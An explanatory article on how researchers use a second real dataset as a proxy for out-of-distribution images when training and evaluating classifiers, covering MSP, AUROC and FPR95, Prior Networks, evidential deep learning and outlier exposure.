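# Using a Second Real Dataset as a Proxy for Out-of-Distribution Inputs in Training and Testing Classifiers

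## What is a proxy dataset, and why do classifiers need one?

A proxy dataset is a second real dataset whose images researchers treat as a sample of everything a classifier never learned. An image classifier sorts pictures into a fixed list of classes. A classifier for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs, has ten: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. A photograph of a house number belongs to none of them, so the classifier's output for it should be uncertain. To train a classifier to give uncertain outputs for unfamiliar pictures, or to test whether it already does, researchers need examples of such pictures. They usually take them from a proxy dataset, such as Street View House Numbers (SVHN).

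Classifiers often fail to give the uncertain output, and part of the reason lies in the last step of their computation. For each image the network computes ten numbers called logits, f₁ to f₁₀, one per class. The softmax function then turns them into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(fᵢ) / [exp(f₁) + … + exp(f₁₀)]

The ten probabilities always add up to 1, and there is no eleventh option for "none of these". Softmax gives each class 10% only if all ten logits are equal, and the exponential magnifies small differences. If nine logits are equal and the other is higher by 3, its class receives 69% of the probability. If it is higher by 6, its class receives 98%. Ordinary training adjusts the logits only on pictures of animals and vehicles, so nothing in it keeps that lead small when the picture shows a house number. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*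 (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) reports that a classifier of handwritten digits, when given random noise, assigned its chosen digit a probability of 91% on average.

### What counts as out-of-distribution

An input is in-distribution (ID) if it comes from the distribution that the classifier was trained on, and out-of-distribution (OOD) otherwise. Most image benchmarks use a simpler working rule, under which an image is ID if it shows an object of a training class and OOD if it doesn't. For a classifier trained on clear photos of dogs and other animals, a photo of a house number is OOD under both definitions, but a photo of a dog in fog is OOD only under the strict one.

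Researchers distinguish two ways in which test data can differ from training data. In semantic shift, the images show classes that were absent from training. In covariate shift, known classes look different because of a change in camera, style, resolution or lighting. *ImageNet-OOD* (Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky, 2023) formally defines semantic shift as having no overlap between test and training labels, and covariate shift as a change in the distribution of images P(x) while P(y|x), the probability of each label given the image, stays the same. The two shifts can occur separately or together. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) gives the example of a deployed vision system, where a semantic shift detector should flag a bicycle if bicycles were not among the training classes, while a covariate shift detector should flag nightfall, when the objects are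 familiar but accuracy is likely to drop.

Researchers disagree on whether covariate shift alone makes an image OOD. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a widely used benchmark, treats a blurry dog as ID because it is still a dog, and *COOkeD* (2025) agrees because the classifier ought to be able to handle such an image. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) instead applies the term OOD to any difference between the training and test distributions, and *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) also counts both kinds of shift. Researchers even classify the same pair of datasets differently. SVHN and MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, both show the numerals 0 to 9, so *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and Liu, 2022) treats SVHN as ID data with a covariate shift for an MNIST classifier. *Visual Concept Networks* (Ganguly and colleagues,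 2024), however, gives the shift from SVHN to MNIST as an example of OOD detection.

The most workable definition is probably the one in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, a survey by Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), which defines OOD inputs as those to which the model cannot, or should not, generalise. Which inputs count as OOD therefore depends on the application. A general photo classifier should cope with fog, but the operators of a medical classifier may want it to abstain on any scan that departs from its training data, even if the only difference is covariate shift. Most of the literature and most benchmarks concern semantic shift.

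Even semantic shift can be ambiguous. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky imagine a classifier with two classes, dog and vehicle. It may in effect have learned to separate animals from vehicles, in which case it is unclear whether a cat is a new class or just an unusual animal. They also describe an alternative approach, failure detection, which ignores class lists and counts an image as ID if the model classifies it correctly and OOD if it does not.

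Proxy data are also divided into near-OOD data, which closely resemble the training classes, and far-OOD data, which plainly do not. *OpenOOD* (2022), the first version of the benchmark, defined near-OOD sets as those that differ from the training set only in their classes, and far-OOD sets as those that also look obviously different. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, photographs of bottles and apples are near, and house numbers are far. This sorting by meaning does not work for the thousand varied classes of ImageNet-1K, so Zhang and colleagues sorted the proxies for that benchmark by how poorly existing detectors performed on them. Because "near" there means little more than "difficult", detectors are expected to do worse on the near group.

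### Why researchers need a stand-in

Developers need a proxy dataset because real OOD inputs are "everything else", which has no distribution to sample from. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 values with 256 levels each, which allows about 10^7,398 different images. Drawing uniformly from these yields static, which looks nothing like the inputs a deployed classifier will receive. Those inputs depend on where people use the classifier and what they point the camera at, which the developer does not know in advance. Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, considered adding OOD examples to the training set but rejected the idea as intractable, since there can be infinitely many of them.

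A proxy dataset replaces the undefined distribution of unfamiliar inputs with a specific one that anyone can download. Strictly, results measured on it apply only to that dataset, and they may not hold for other unfamiliar inputs.

Researchers use proxies in training, tuning and testing. In training, the proxy supplies auxiliary outliers, which are images on which the classifier learns to be uncertain. Prior Networks, for example, require such data, and *Prior Networks for Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2018) suggests CIFAR-100 as the outlier set for a CIFAR-10 model. In tuning, developers use the proxy to choose a detector's settings, such as its threshold. In testing, the proxy serves as an OOD test set, which researchers use only to measure how well unfamiliar images can be told from familiar ones, not to adjust the classifier or the detector.

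Zhang and colleagues use separate outlier data for training, tuning and testing. For CIFAR-10, they train with outliers from 597 ImageNet classes, tune on 1,000 Tiny ImageNet images from 20 classes, and test on the remaining Tiny ImageNet images and five other datasets. No class may appear in more than one of the three sets. If training and test outliers shared classes, the classifier would already have seen labelled examples of classes it is supposed to find unfamiliar, and the task would become ordinary supervised classification. The earlier version of their benchmark had this overlap.

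Ten datasets turn up again and again:

| Dataset | Contents |
|---|---|
| MNIST | Greyscale images of handwritten digits |
| Omniglot | Handwritten characters from many alphabets |
| CIFAR-10 | Small colour photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle |
| CIFAR-100 | Photographs from the same source as CIFAR-10, in 100 other classes |
| SVHN | House-number digits cropped from street photographs |
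| LSUN | Photographs of ten kinds of scene |
| Tiny ImageNet | Reduced photographs from 200 ImageNet classes |
| ImageNet-1K | About 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 classes |
| Places | Photographs of scenes; the usual version is Places365 |
| Textures | Images of surface patterns |

Each of these datasets is OOD only relative to a classifier's training data. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, for example, can each serve as a proxy for a classifier trained on the other. Calling a dataset OOD also assumes that it contains none of the training classes. Contamination, where data labelled OOD does include some of those classes, is common enough to distort results.

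### The standard test

Hendrycks and Gimpel set the pattern for testing. According to *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), they coined the phrase "out-of-distribution detection" and repurposed existing datasets because earlier work on anomalies often relied on poor or proprietary data. Their procedure starts with a classifier trained in the ordinary way on one dataset. The experimenter then runs the classifier on a mixture of that dataset's held-out test images and images from a different dataset (resized where necessary). Each image receives a detection score, which is higher the more the image appears to be ID. A good detector gives higher scores to images from the first dataset than to images from the second.

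Hendrycks and Gimpel used the maximum softmax probability (MSP) as their score, which is the probability of the predicted class. If a classifier gives "ship" 83% and divides the rest among the other nine classes, the MSP is 0.83. MSP is a post-hoc detector, meaning it needs only the output of an existing classifier, with no retraining. To turn a score s into a decision, one picks a threshold τ, accepts the image as ID if s ≥ τ, and rejects it as OOD otherwise.

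The same probabilities that averaged 91% for random noise can still be used for detection, because detection depends only on the order of the scores. If real digits mostly score higher than noise, a threshold between them helps tell the two apart.

Manchingal (2025) still uses this design in *Epistemic Deep Learning*, a thesis on classifiers that represent their own uncertainty. It pairs CIFAR-10 with SVHN, and MNIST with Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images.

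### Measuring a detector

Suppose a CIFAR-10 classifier processes ten of its own test images and five house numbers, and produces these MSP scores:

- ID: 0.99, 0.98, 0.97, 0.95, 0.93, 0.90, 0.86, 0.80, 0.71, 0.52
- OOD: 0.96, 0.84, 0.67, 0.60, 0.45

Accuracy would be a poor measure. A detector that accepted every image would be right on ten out of fifteen, or 67%, without detecting anything, and that figure would change with the proportions of the mixture.

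Hendrycks and Gimpel therefore used AUROC, the probability that a random ID input scores higher than a random OOD input. Ten ID images and five OOD images make fifty pairs. Three ID images score higher than the house number at 0.96, and seven score higher than the one at 0.84. Nine score higher than each of those at 0.67 and 0.60, and all ten score higher than the one at 0.45. The ID image scores higher in 3 + 7 + 9 + 9 + 10 = 38 pairs, so the AUROC is 38/50, or 76%. A tie would count as half a pair. Random scores would give 50%, and perfect separation would give 100%.

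The name stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". The curve plots the share of ID images accepted against the share of OOD images accepted as the threshold falls. In the example, each house number moves the curve one fifth to the right, at a height equal to the share of ID images already accepted. These heights are 0.3, 0.7, 0.9, 0.9 and 1.0, so the area is 0.2 times their sum, again 0.76.

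MSP did well by this measure in the original experiments. Hendrycks and Gimpel report an AUROC of 95% for CIFAR-10 against photographs of scenes and 96% for MNIST against Omniglot. For MNIST against notMNIST, a set of letters in printed typefaces, it was 85%, although the classifier gave the letters an average top probability of 92%. In their text experiments, proxies closer to the training data were harder to detect. A classifier trained on fifteen newsgroup topics separated them from five held-out topics with an AUROC of 75%. A grammatical tagger trained on newspaper text reached only 61% against weblogs, which they described as atypically close to the training data.

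AUROC does not depend on a threshold, but a working system must have one. At a threshold of 0.70, the example detector accepts nine of the ten ID images, a true positive rate of 90%. It also accepts two of the five house numbers, those scored 0.96 and 0.84, so its false positive rate is 40%. Since both rates change with the threshold, a comparison between detectors has to fix one of them. FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs accepted as ID when the threshold accepts 95% of ID inputs, so lower is better. No threshold can accept exactly 95% of ten images, so the threshold must drop to 0.52, which accepts all ten. It also accepts four of the five house numbers, for an FPR95 of 80%.

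Some papers define FPR at 95% the other way round, treating OOD rather than ID as the "positive" class, as Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023) point out in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*. The figure is then the share of ID images wrongly rejected when the detector catches 95% of the OOD images. In the example, catching all five house numbers means rejecting everything that scores up to 0.96, including seven of the ten ID images, so the same scores give 70% instead of 80%. AUROC is the same either way. Both conventions were still in use in May 2026, when *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) counted accepted OOD inputs and *What Information Matters?* (2026) counted rejected ID inputs. Counting accepted OOD inputs has a practical advantage, because the threshold then depends only on ID data,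 which developers have.

### When the two measures disagree

AUROC and FPR95 can rank detectors in opposite orders. For example, a second detector might give two of the five house numbers higher scores than any ID image and the other three lower scores than any ID image. Thirty of its fifty pairs are in the right order, so its AUROC is 60%, below MSP's 76%. But a threshold that accepts every ID image lets in only two house numbers, so its FPR95 is 40%, half that of MSP. The measures disagree because AUROC penalises an OOD image more heavily the more ID images it outranks, while FPR95 counts every OOD image above the threshold equally.

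FPR95 depends instead on the lowest-scoring ID images, because they determine how low the threshold must be. In the example, removing the one ID image that scores 0.52 raises the threshold to 0.71 and lowers MSP's FPR95 from 80% to 40%. MSP's AUROC rises only from 76% to 82%.

Real results show the same conflict. Liang and colleagues tested MSP on a CIFAR-100 classifier. Its AUROC was 81.8% for Gaussian noise and 70.4% for reduced Tiny ImageNet photographs, suggesting the noise was easier to detect. Yet its FPR95 was 82.2% for the photographs and 95.4% for the noise, meaning that the detector let through nearly all of the noise at that threshold. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) is a benchmark for detectors in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error. For each type of anomaly, it lists the detector with the best AUROC separately from the one with the best false positive rate,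 though the measures tend to favour the same few detectors for the simpler anomalies.

Both numbers are hard to interpret without knowing which proxy was used. For MSP on ImageNet-1K, Zhang and colleagues found an average AUROC of 76% on near-OOD sets and 85% on far-OOD sets, as one would expect. But on CIFAR-100, the average was 80% on the near sets and 78% on the far ones. The choice of proxy can also change which detector performs better. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues compared ODIN and SNGP as detectors for CIFAR-10. ODIN, Liang and colleagues' method, rescales the softmax and slightly alters each image before scoring it. SNGP is a network built to preserve distances between inputs. With thresholds that accepted 95% of CIFAR-10 images, ODIN accepted 4% of Tiny ImageNet images and SNGP accepted 14%, but on SVHN, ODIN accepted 51% and SNGP 5%.

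## How does a Prior Network learn uncertainty from a second dataset?

A Prior Network is a classifier that outputs a distribution over possible class probabilities for each image, rather than a single set of probabilities. It is trained to make that distribution wide on examples from a proxy dataset. Malinin and Gales (2018) proposed the design in *Predictive Uncertainty Estimation via Prior Networks* because a single set of probabilities cannot show why a classifier is unsure. An output of 50% cat and 50% dog could mean that the photograph shows a small furry animal in poor light, or that it shows nothing the classifier has learned about.

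### Three sources of uncertainty

Malinin and Gales distinguish data, model and distributional uncertainty. Data uncertainty is inherent in the data, for example because two classes look alike or the labels are noisy, so more training data does not remove it. Model uncertainty arises because a limited training set leaves many settings of the network's parameters equally plausible, and it shrinks as the training set grows. Distributional uncertainty arises when the test image comes from a different distribution than the training images. The distinction is useful in practice because a developer who sees high distributional uncertainty, for instance, knows to collect training data of the new kind.

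Earlier Bayesian methods treated distributional uncertainty as part of model uncertainty and estimated both from how much several predictions for the same input differ. The predictions come from separately trained networks (an ensemble) or from repeated runs of one network with random units switched off (Monte Carlo dropout). Ideally, they are similar for familiar images and differ for unfamiliar ones, but this is hard to guarantee, and each estimate requires several runs. A Prior Network is a single network that directly outputs the distribution over predictions that an ideal ensemble would produce.

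In symbols, the probability of class c for an image x, given training data D, is

P(c | x, D) = ∬ P(c | μ) p(μ | x, θ) p(θ | D) dμ dθ

Here μ is a list of class probabilities and θ stands for the network's parameters. The three factors correspond to data, distributional and model uncertainty, in that order. Malinin and Gales use one trained network and replace the last factor with a single value of θ, so their Prior Networks don't measure model uncertainty.

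### The same probabilities with different precision

For the middle factor they chose the Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over lists of probabilities. With K classes it has K positive parameters, the concentrations α₁ to α_K, and its density is proportional to

μ₁^(α₁−1) × μ₂^(α₂−1) × … × μ_K^(α_K−1)

The average probability of class c is α_c/α₀, where α₀ is the sum of the concentrations. This sum is called the precision, and a higher precision means a sharper distribution. Three examples with three classes show what it adds:

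| Concentrations | Precision | Average probabilities | Standard deviation of the first probability | Differential entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | 3 | 33%, 33%, 33% | 24 points | −0.7 |
| (50, 50, 50) | 150 | 33%, 33%, 33% | 4 points | −3.8 |
| (101, 1, 1) | 103 | 98%, 1%, 1% | 1 point | −7.3 |

The first two rows give identical class probabilities, so MSP is 33% for both. But (1, 1, 1) is flat, meaning that every list of probabilities is equally likely, including those that give one class 98%. Malinin and Gales want this output for an unfamiliar image. With (50, 50, 50), nearly all the density lies close to 33% each, which suits a familiar kind of image that could belong to any of the three classes. Differential entropy, in the last column, measures how spread out the density is and is highest for the flat distribution. Mutual information is the entropy of the average probability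 list minus the average entropy of the possible lists. It is 0.27 for (1, 1, 1) and 0.007 for (50, 50, 50). Both measures rise with unfamiliarity, so they need a minus sign when used as a detection score in which higher means more ID.

An ordinary classifier can be read as a Dirichlet network. If each concentration is the exponential of a logit, α_c = exp(f_c), then the Dirichlet's mean, α_c/α₀, is exactly the softmax. Adding 3.9 to all three logits turns concentrations of (1, 1, 1) into about (50, 50, 50) and leaves every probability unchanged. Cross-entropy, the usual training loss, depends only on the probability of the correct class. Ordinary training therefore leaves the precision α₀ arbitrary, and Malinin and Gales had to change the loss to give it a meaning.

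### The loss

Their loss has one term for ID images and one for OOD images:

L(θ) = E_ID[ KL( Dir(α̂) ‖ p(μ | x, θ) ) ] + E_OOD[ KL( Dir(1, …, 1) ‖ p(μ | x, θ) ) ]

E is an average over images. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. The ID term trains the network to output a sharp Dirichlet at the correct class. The developer sets the precision of this target by hand, at 100 for CIFAR-10 and 1,000 for MNIST and SVHN. A target with all its weight on one class makes optimisation difficult, so the other classes each get a little. With 1% for each wrong class, the CIFAR-10 target would be 91 for the correct class and 1 for each of the other nine. For CIFAR-10 and SVHN, Malinin and Gales also added ordinary cross-entropy to keep the classifier accurate.

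The OOD term trains the network to output a flat Dirichlet for OOD inputs. Suppose a three-class network outputs the Dirichlet parameters (50, 50, 50) for an image of a house number. Its class probabilities are all 1/3, which is as uncertain as they can be, but the OOD term is still about 55. It falls to zero only when the parameters are (1, 1, 1).

The OOD term in a Prior Network's loss is an average over OOD images, but nobody can sample from all the images outside the training distribution. As a substitute, Malinin and Gales suggest using either synthetic points that a generative model places on the boundary of the training data or a different real dataset.

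### Generated outliers and real ones

Both ideas appear in Lee, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *Training Confidence-calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples*. Their classifier is an ordinary softmax network, and their "confidence loss" adds to cross-entropy a penalty on outliers:

β × KL( uniform ‖ P(y | x) )

The penalty is zero when the classifier gives every class the same probability, and the weight β sets its strength. Unlike the Prior Network loss, the penalty is the same for (1, 1, 1) and (50, 50, 50). Later work, called outlier exposure, built on the same idea of training on outliers.

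Lee and colleagues concluded from an experiment that outliers should lie close to the training data. They trained a small network on two clusters of points in a plane and added 100 outliers. When they scattered the outliers over a square 100 units wide, the network remained overconfident in regions near the clusters. When they drew the same number from a square 40 units wide, it was confident only on the clusters and uncertain across the rest of the larger square.

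Lee and colleagues adapted a generative adversarial network to produce image outliers close to the training data. Normally, a generator makes images, a discriminator learns to distinguish them from real training images, and the generator improves until the two are hard to separate. Lee and colleagues added a second goal that rewards the generator for images on which the classifier is uncertain. Together, the two goals favour images at the edge of the training distribution. The classifier and the generator take turns training so that each improves the other.

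They then compared generated outliers with real ones. The table gives the AUROC of MSP, in percent, on two datasets that no classifier had seen in training:

| Classifier trained on | Outliers | Tiny ImageNet | LSUN |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | None | 39.6 | 40.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | Real (SVHN) | 31.8 | 34.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | Generated | 72.0 | 75.1 |
| SVHN | None | 64.6 | 61.8 |
| SVHN | Real (CIFAR-10) | 100.0 | 100.0 |
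| SVHN | Generated | 99.6 | 99.6 |

Training on generated outliers worked much better than training on house numbers (SVHN) for the CIFAR-10 classifier, but slightly worse than training on real photographs for the house-number classifier. Training on SVHN taught the CIFAR-10 classifier to detect SVHN, with an AUROC of 99.9%, but made it worse at detecting the other photographs. Lee and colleagues suggest that house numbers don't cover the other test sets well.

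The CIFAR-10 rows call for some caution, because the 40% AUROC is worse than chance and came from a plain classifier that was only 80% accurate. The plain CIFAR-10 network of Malinin and Gales was 92% accurate. With the same score, it reached AUROCs of 88% and 90% on the same two proxies, well above the result with generated outliers. Lee and colleagues also chose β and other training settings using 1,000 images from each OOD dataset.

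A more obvious remedy is to add an eleventh class, "none of these", and train the classifier on outliers with that label. Lee and colleagues tried this with CIFAR-10 as the main dataset and SVHN as the outliers. The extra class detected SVHN with an AUROC of 99.8%, but its AUROC on Tiny ImageNet was only 5%, which means that Tiny ImageNet photographs nearly always received a lower outlier score than CIFAR-10's own test images. They attribute the failure to overfitting, because the extra class had come to represent the house numbers in SVHN.

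### What the Prior Networks achieved

Malinin and Gales compared Prior Networks with a plain network and with Monte Carlo dropout. The plain network and dropout are scored here by the entropy of their class probabilities, which is highest when all classes are equally likely, and the Prior Network by its differential entropy. The figures are AUROC in percent:

| Trained on | Tested against | Plain network | Monte Carlo dropout | Prior Network |
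|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Omniglot | 98.8 | 99.2 | 100.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 90.8 | 90.6 | 98.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN | 91.4 | 90.9 | 94.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet | 88.7 | 89.2 | 94.6 |

The improvement came with only a small rise in CIFAR-10 error, from 8.0% to 8.5%. But the comparison is uneven, because only the Prior Network had trained on outliers. Very little of the gain comes from the Dirichlet measures. MSP computed from the same Prior Network already scores 98.1% on SVHN, 94.4% on LSUN and 94.3% on Tiny ImageNet, and differential entropy adds less than half a point. A softmax classifier trained on the same outliers might have done about as well, but the image experiments didn't include one.

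Malinin and Gales explain this by noting that the classes of MNIST and CIFAR-10 are distinct, so there is little data uncertainty to confuse with unfamiliarity. To create more data uncertainty, they added heavy noise to the MNIST experiment during both training and testing. The plain network's AUROC against Omniglot fell from 98.8% to 58.4%, because its entropy was now high for noisy digits too. The Prior Network's differential entropy still achieved 99.8%. This is the best evidence in the paper that precision carries information that class probabilities lack, although it comes from an artificial setting.

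The CIFAR-10 network was trained with CIFAR-100 as its outlier data, the SVHN network with CIFAR-10, and the MNIST network with synthetic images. The synthetic images came from factor analysis, a statistical model that describes each image as a combination of hidden factors (here 50). Malinin and Gales increased the variance of the factors to push the images towards the edge of the digit data.

The training outliers came from CIFAR-100, which resembles Tiny ImageNet most, LSUN less and SVHN hardly at all. Tiny ImageNet also shares some classes with CIFAR-10, which makes its result harder to interpret. SVHN's AUROC rose most over the plain network, by 7.7 points, compared with 5.9 for Tiny ImageNet and 3.2 for LSUN. If the network had only learned to recognise CIFAR-100, SVHN should have gained least. Training on one proxy evidently helped with a very different one here, though SVHN's house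 numbers also differ most from CIFAR-10. On held-out CIFAR-100 images, the AUROC was 95.8%.

The SVHN network scored at least 99.8% on every test set, but two of those were CIFAR-10, the source of its training outliers, and CIFAR-100, which closely resembles it. The MNIST network was tested on a more unusual proxy, Semeion, a small set of greyscale handwritten digits that differ from MNIST mainly in having no empty margin. It separated them from MNIST with an AUROC of 99.7%, compared with 92.9% for the plain network. The paper treats this as a success, but under the working rule of most image benchmarks, a handwritten 7 is ID for a digit classifier with or without a margin, so rejecting it is a mistake.

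### Why the divergence was reversed

The original loss had a flaw that got worse as the number of classes increased. *Reverse KL-Divergence Training of Prior Networks* (Malinin and Gales, 2019) traced it to the order of the two distributions in the KL divergence, which matters because the divergence is not symmetric.

Consider a three-class problem with a group of near-identical images, half of them labelled cat and half dog. The target is (101, 1, 1) for the first half and (1, 101, 1) for the second, but the network has to give all the images essentially the same output. On average, the original loss compares that output with a mixture of the two targets, which peaks at the cat and dog corners. The forward divergence, KL(target ‖ output), becomes very large wherever the target has density and the output has almost none, so the output must spread to cover both peaks. The best fit is roughly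 (0.28, 0.28, 0.17). Its precision is 0.7, lower than the 3 of the flat Dirichlet reserved for OOD images, so precision would wrongly mark an ambiguous cat-or-dog image as further out of distribution than an actual OOD image, such as a house number.

The reverse divergence, KL(output ‖ target), is instead minimized by averaging the target concentrations, which gives (51, 51, 1). This distribution has a single sharp peak halfway between cat and dog and a precision of 103, so it correctly represents a familiar image with an uncertain label.

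The experiments support the analysis. Without cross-entropy, a CIFAR-10 Prior Network had an error rate of 14.7% with the forward divergence and 7.5% with the reverse, compared with 8.0% for a plain network. The reverse divergence also improved detection. With CIFAR-100 again as outliers and mutual information as the measure, AUROC rose from 91.6% to 95.7% on LSUN and from 92.4% to 95.7% on Tiny ImageNet, but only from 97.8% to 98.2% on SVHN.

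The new loss also allowed training on CIFAR-100's hundred classes, with Tiny ImageNet as outliers, but the choice of proxy began to matter. The network separated CIFAR-100 from LSUN with an AUROC of 100%. Against CIFAR-10 it reached only 57.8%, while an ensemble of five plain networks trained without outliers reached 76.5%. Malinin and Gales attribute the weak result to how well the classifier had learned its own classes and to the outlier data, not to the loss, and call for work on how to choose such data.

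### Methods that train without outliers

*Prior and Posterior Networks* (Ulmer, Hardmeier and Frellsen, 2021) surveys the methods that developed from this idea, now usually called evidential deep learning. It divides prior networks into OOD-dependent methods, which need outliers in training, and OOD-free methods. Both of Malinin and Gales's versions are OOD-dependent.

The OOD-free method that gave the family its name outputs an amount of "evidence" for each class, zero or more, and adds 1 to each amount to get the concentrations. An image with no evidence for any class therefore gets the flat Dirichlet. During training, a penalty discourages evidence for wrong classes, in the hope that unfamiliar images will produce little evidence too. But the network learns to output little evidence only from training images that are hard to classify. *Knowledge from Uncertainty in Evidential Deep Learning*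 (Davies, Cerutti and colleagues, 2023) argues that the method therefore mixes up difficulty and unfamiliarity. In its experiments, the total evidence was closely tied to the true class of an image or text, because some classes attract more errors than others. In some text tasks, the total alone identified the class about as accurately as the classifier did. Prior Networks, and a variant of evidential learning that generates its own outliers, showed this effect weakly or not at all.

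Posterior networks instead estimate how densely the training images of each class lie around the features of a new image, multiply this density by the number of training images in the class, and add the result to a flat prior of (1, …, 1). Far from all training data, the density should be close to zero, so the output should return to the prior without training on outliers. Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024) explain in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?* that the inventors of this design wanted to avoid the arbitrary concentrations that networks can produce on unseen data when they output concentrations directly.

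Shen and colleagues also proved that several of these methods, including reverse-KL Prior Networks and posterior networks, minimise the same objective apart from the optional OOD term. For an ID image, each concentration in the ideal output is 1 plus the true class probability times a constant set by the developer. With a constant of 100, the ambiguous cat-or-dog image gets (51, 51, 1) whether the training set holds a thousand images or a billion. Epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge, should shrink as data accumulate, but the uncertainty given by these concentrations does not. Shen and colleagues conclude that the methods are better understood as OOD detectors than as measures of epistemic uncertainty.

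Researchers are still looking for fixes. *Variational Inference for Evidential Deep Learning* (2026) places a strict upper limit on the evidence a network can output. *Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models* (2025) changes how the loss regularises evidence, and reports that AUROC for CIFAR-100 against SVHN rose from 63.3% to 88.2% for models fine-tuned on five images per class. So even methods that need no outliers in training are still tested on a proxy dataset. That experiment scored each input as 1 minus the highest class probability, which is the same for Dirichlet parameters of (1, 1, 1) and (50, 50, 50). The higher AUROC therefore shows better OOD detection, but is little evidence that the precision is right.

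In November 2026, Hofman, Damke and colleagues, in *probly*, compared a wide range of uncertainty methods on ImageNet classifiers, with Textures and the nature photographs of iNaturalist as far-OOD data. Evidential deep learning and posterior networks were among the worst performers, while ensembles clearly beat a plain network. Evidential deep learning and posterior networks also did worse than the plain network at picking out images that the classifier was likely to get wrong, a test that involves no proxy dataset. *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (2024) had noted that many authors claimed state-of-the-art results for evidential learning on tasks such as OOD detection, which this comparison contradicts.

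Hofman and colleagues describe OOD detection as the usual proxy for the quality of epistemic uncertainty. The inference is loose because, as *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) argues, epistemic uncertainty concerns which label is correct, not whether an image is OOD. *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (2025) adds that, unlike in other tests of uncertainty, the task itself depends on how researchers construct the OOD examples.

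## Does training on one outlier dataset help with other unfamiliar inputs?

Training on one outlier dataset often helps a classifier detect other unfamiliar inputs, but the benefit can disappear when those inputs look more like the training classes than like the outliers. In early experiments, training on CIFAR-100 also helped Malinin and Gales's network detect house numbers, but training on house numbers made Lee and colleagues' network worse at detecting other photographs. Outlier exposure is the best-known attempt to extend the benefit to unfamiliar inputs in general. It keeps an ordinary softmax classifier but also trains it on a large, varied set of outliers.

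### The loss

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, add one term to the usual classification loss:

L = E_ID[ −log p_y(x) ] + λ × E_out[ H(U; p(x′)) ]

The first term is ordinary cross-entropy, with p_y as the probability of the correct class. The second term is the average of H(U; p) over the auxiliary outliers x′, where U is the uniform distribution over the K classes and H(U; p) = −(log p₁ + … + log p_K)/K. With ten classes, H is lowest, at 2.30, when every class gets 10%. If one class gets 91% and the others 1% each, H is 4.15. The weight λ sets how much the second term counts relative to the first.

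H(U; p) equals Lee and colleagues' divergence penalty plus a constant, log K, so the two have the same effect on training. Hendrycks and colleagues differed from Lee and colleagues in the outliers they used and in their test conditions. Lee and colleagues tuned a separate classifier for each test dataset, while Hendrycks and colleagues used one classifier for all of them, with λ set to 0.5 for images and 1 for text. They chose these values using artificial outliers, such as noise, averages of two images, and images cut into shuffled tiles.

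In most experiments they fine-tuned an already trained classifier, using ten passes through the data for CIFAR-10. Its error on ordinary test images barely changed, rising from 5.16% to 5.27%. Including the outliers from the start of training took longer but gave an error of 4.26% and better detection. These error rates were measured only on familiar-looking images, and *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* found that outlier exposure lowered accuracy under covariate shift.

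### The outlier datasets

For classifiers of house numbers and CIFAR images, Hendrycks and colleagues took the outliers from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel pictures from the web. They removed every picture that also appears in the CIFAR datasets, but other pictures of the same classes may have remained. For larger images, they used ImageNet-22K, a version of ImageNet with about 22,000 classes, after removing the images in ImageNet-1K. For text classifiers, they used sentences from Wikipedia as outliers.

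The creators of 80 Million Tiny Images withdrew it in 2020 because it contained offensive images and derogatory labels. Hendrycks and colleagues had already released a substitute with their code, a subset of 300,000 images that excludes pictures of CIFAR, Places and LSUN classes and pictures with "divisive metadata". Another common replacement is the set of 597 ImageNet classes that Zhang and colleagues use for training in their benchmark.

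### Gains on new test sets

The table gives the average AUROC of MSP, in percent, over test datasets that took no part in training or tuning:

| Classifier trained on | Outliers | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 80 Million Tiny Images | 98.0 | 100.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 80 Million Tiny Images | 89.3 | 97.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | 80 Million Tiny Images | 73.1 | 87.9 |
| Tiny ImageNet | ImageNet-22K | 64.9 | 92.2 |
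| Places365 | ImageNet-22K | 66.5 | 90.6 |
| Newsgroup posts | Wikipedia | 82.7 | 97.7 |
| Film reviews | Wikipedia | 61.6 | 89.3 |

The training outliers did not have to resemble the outliers used for testing. Training the SVHN classifier with web photographs as outliers raised its AUROC for detecting emojis and other icons from 96.4% to 99.8%.

But the averages include two cases where training on the outlier dataset barely helped. AUROC rose from 75.4% to 75.7% for the CIFAR-100 classifier tested against CIFAR-10, and from 61.5% to 63.1% for the Places365 classifier tested against 69 other scene categories. In both cases, the unfamiliar classes look much like the ones the classifier was trained on. The averages also include artificial noise and blobs, which the CIFAR-100 classifier became very good at detecting. On its five real test sets alone, its average AUROC rose from 73.1% to 83.5%.

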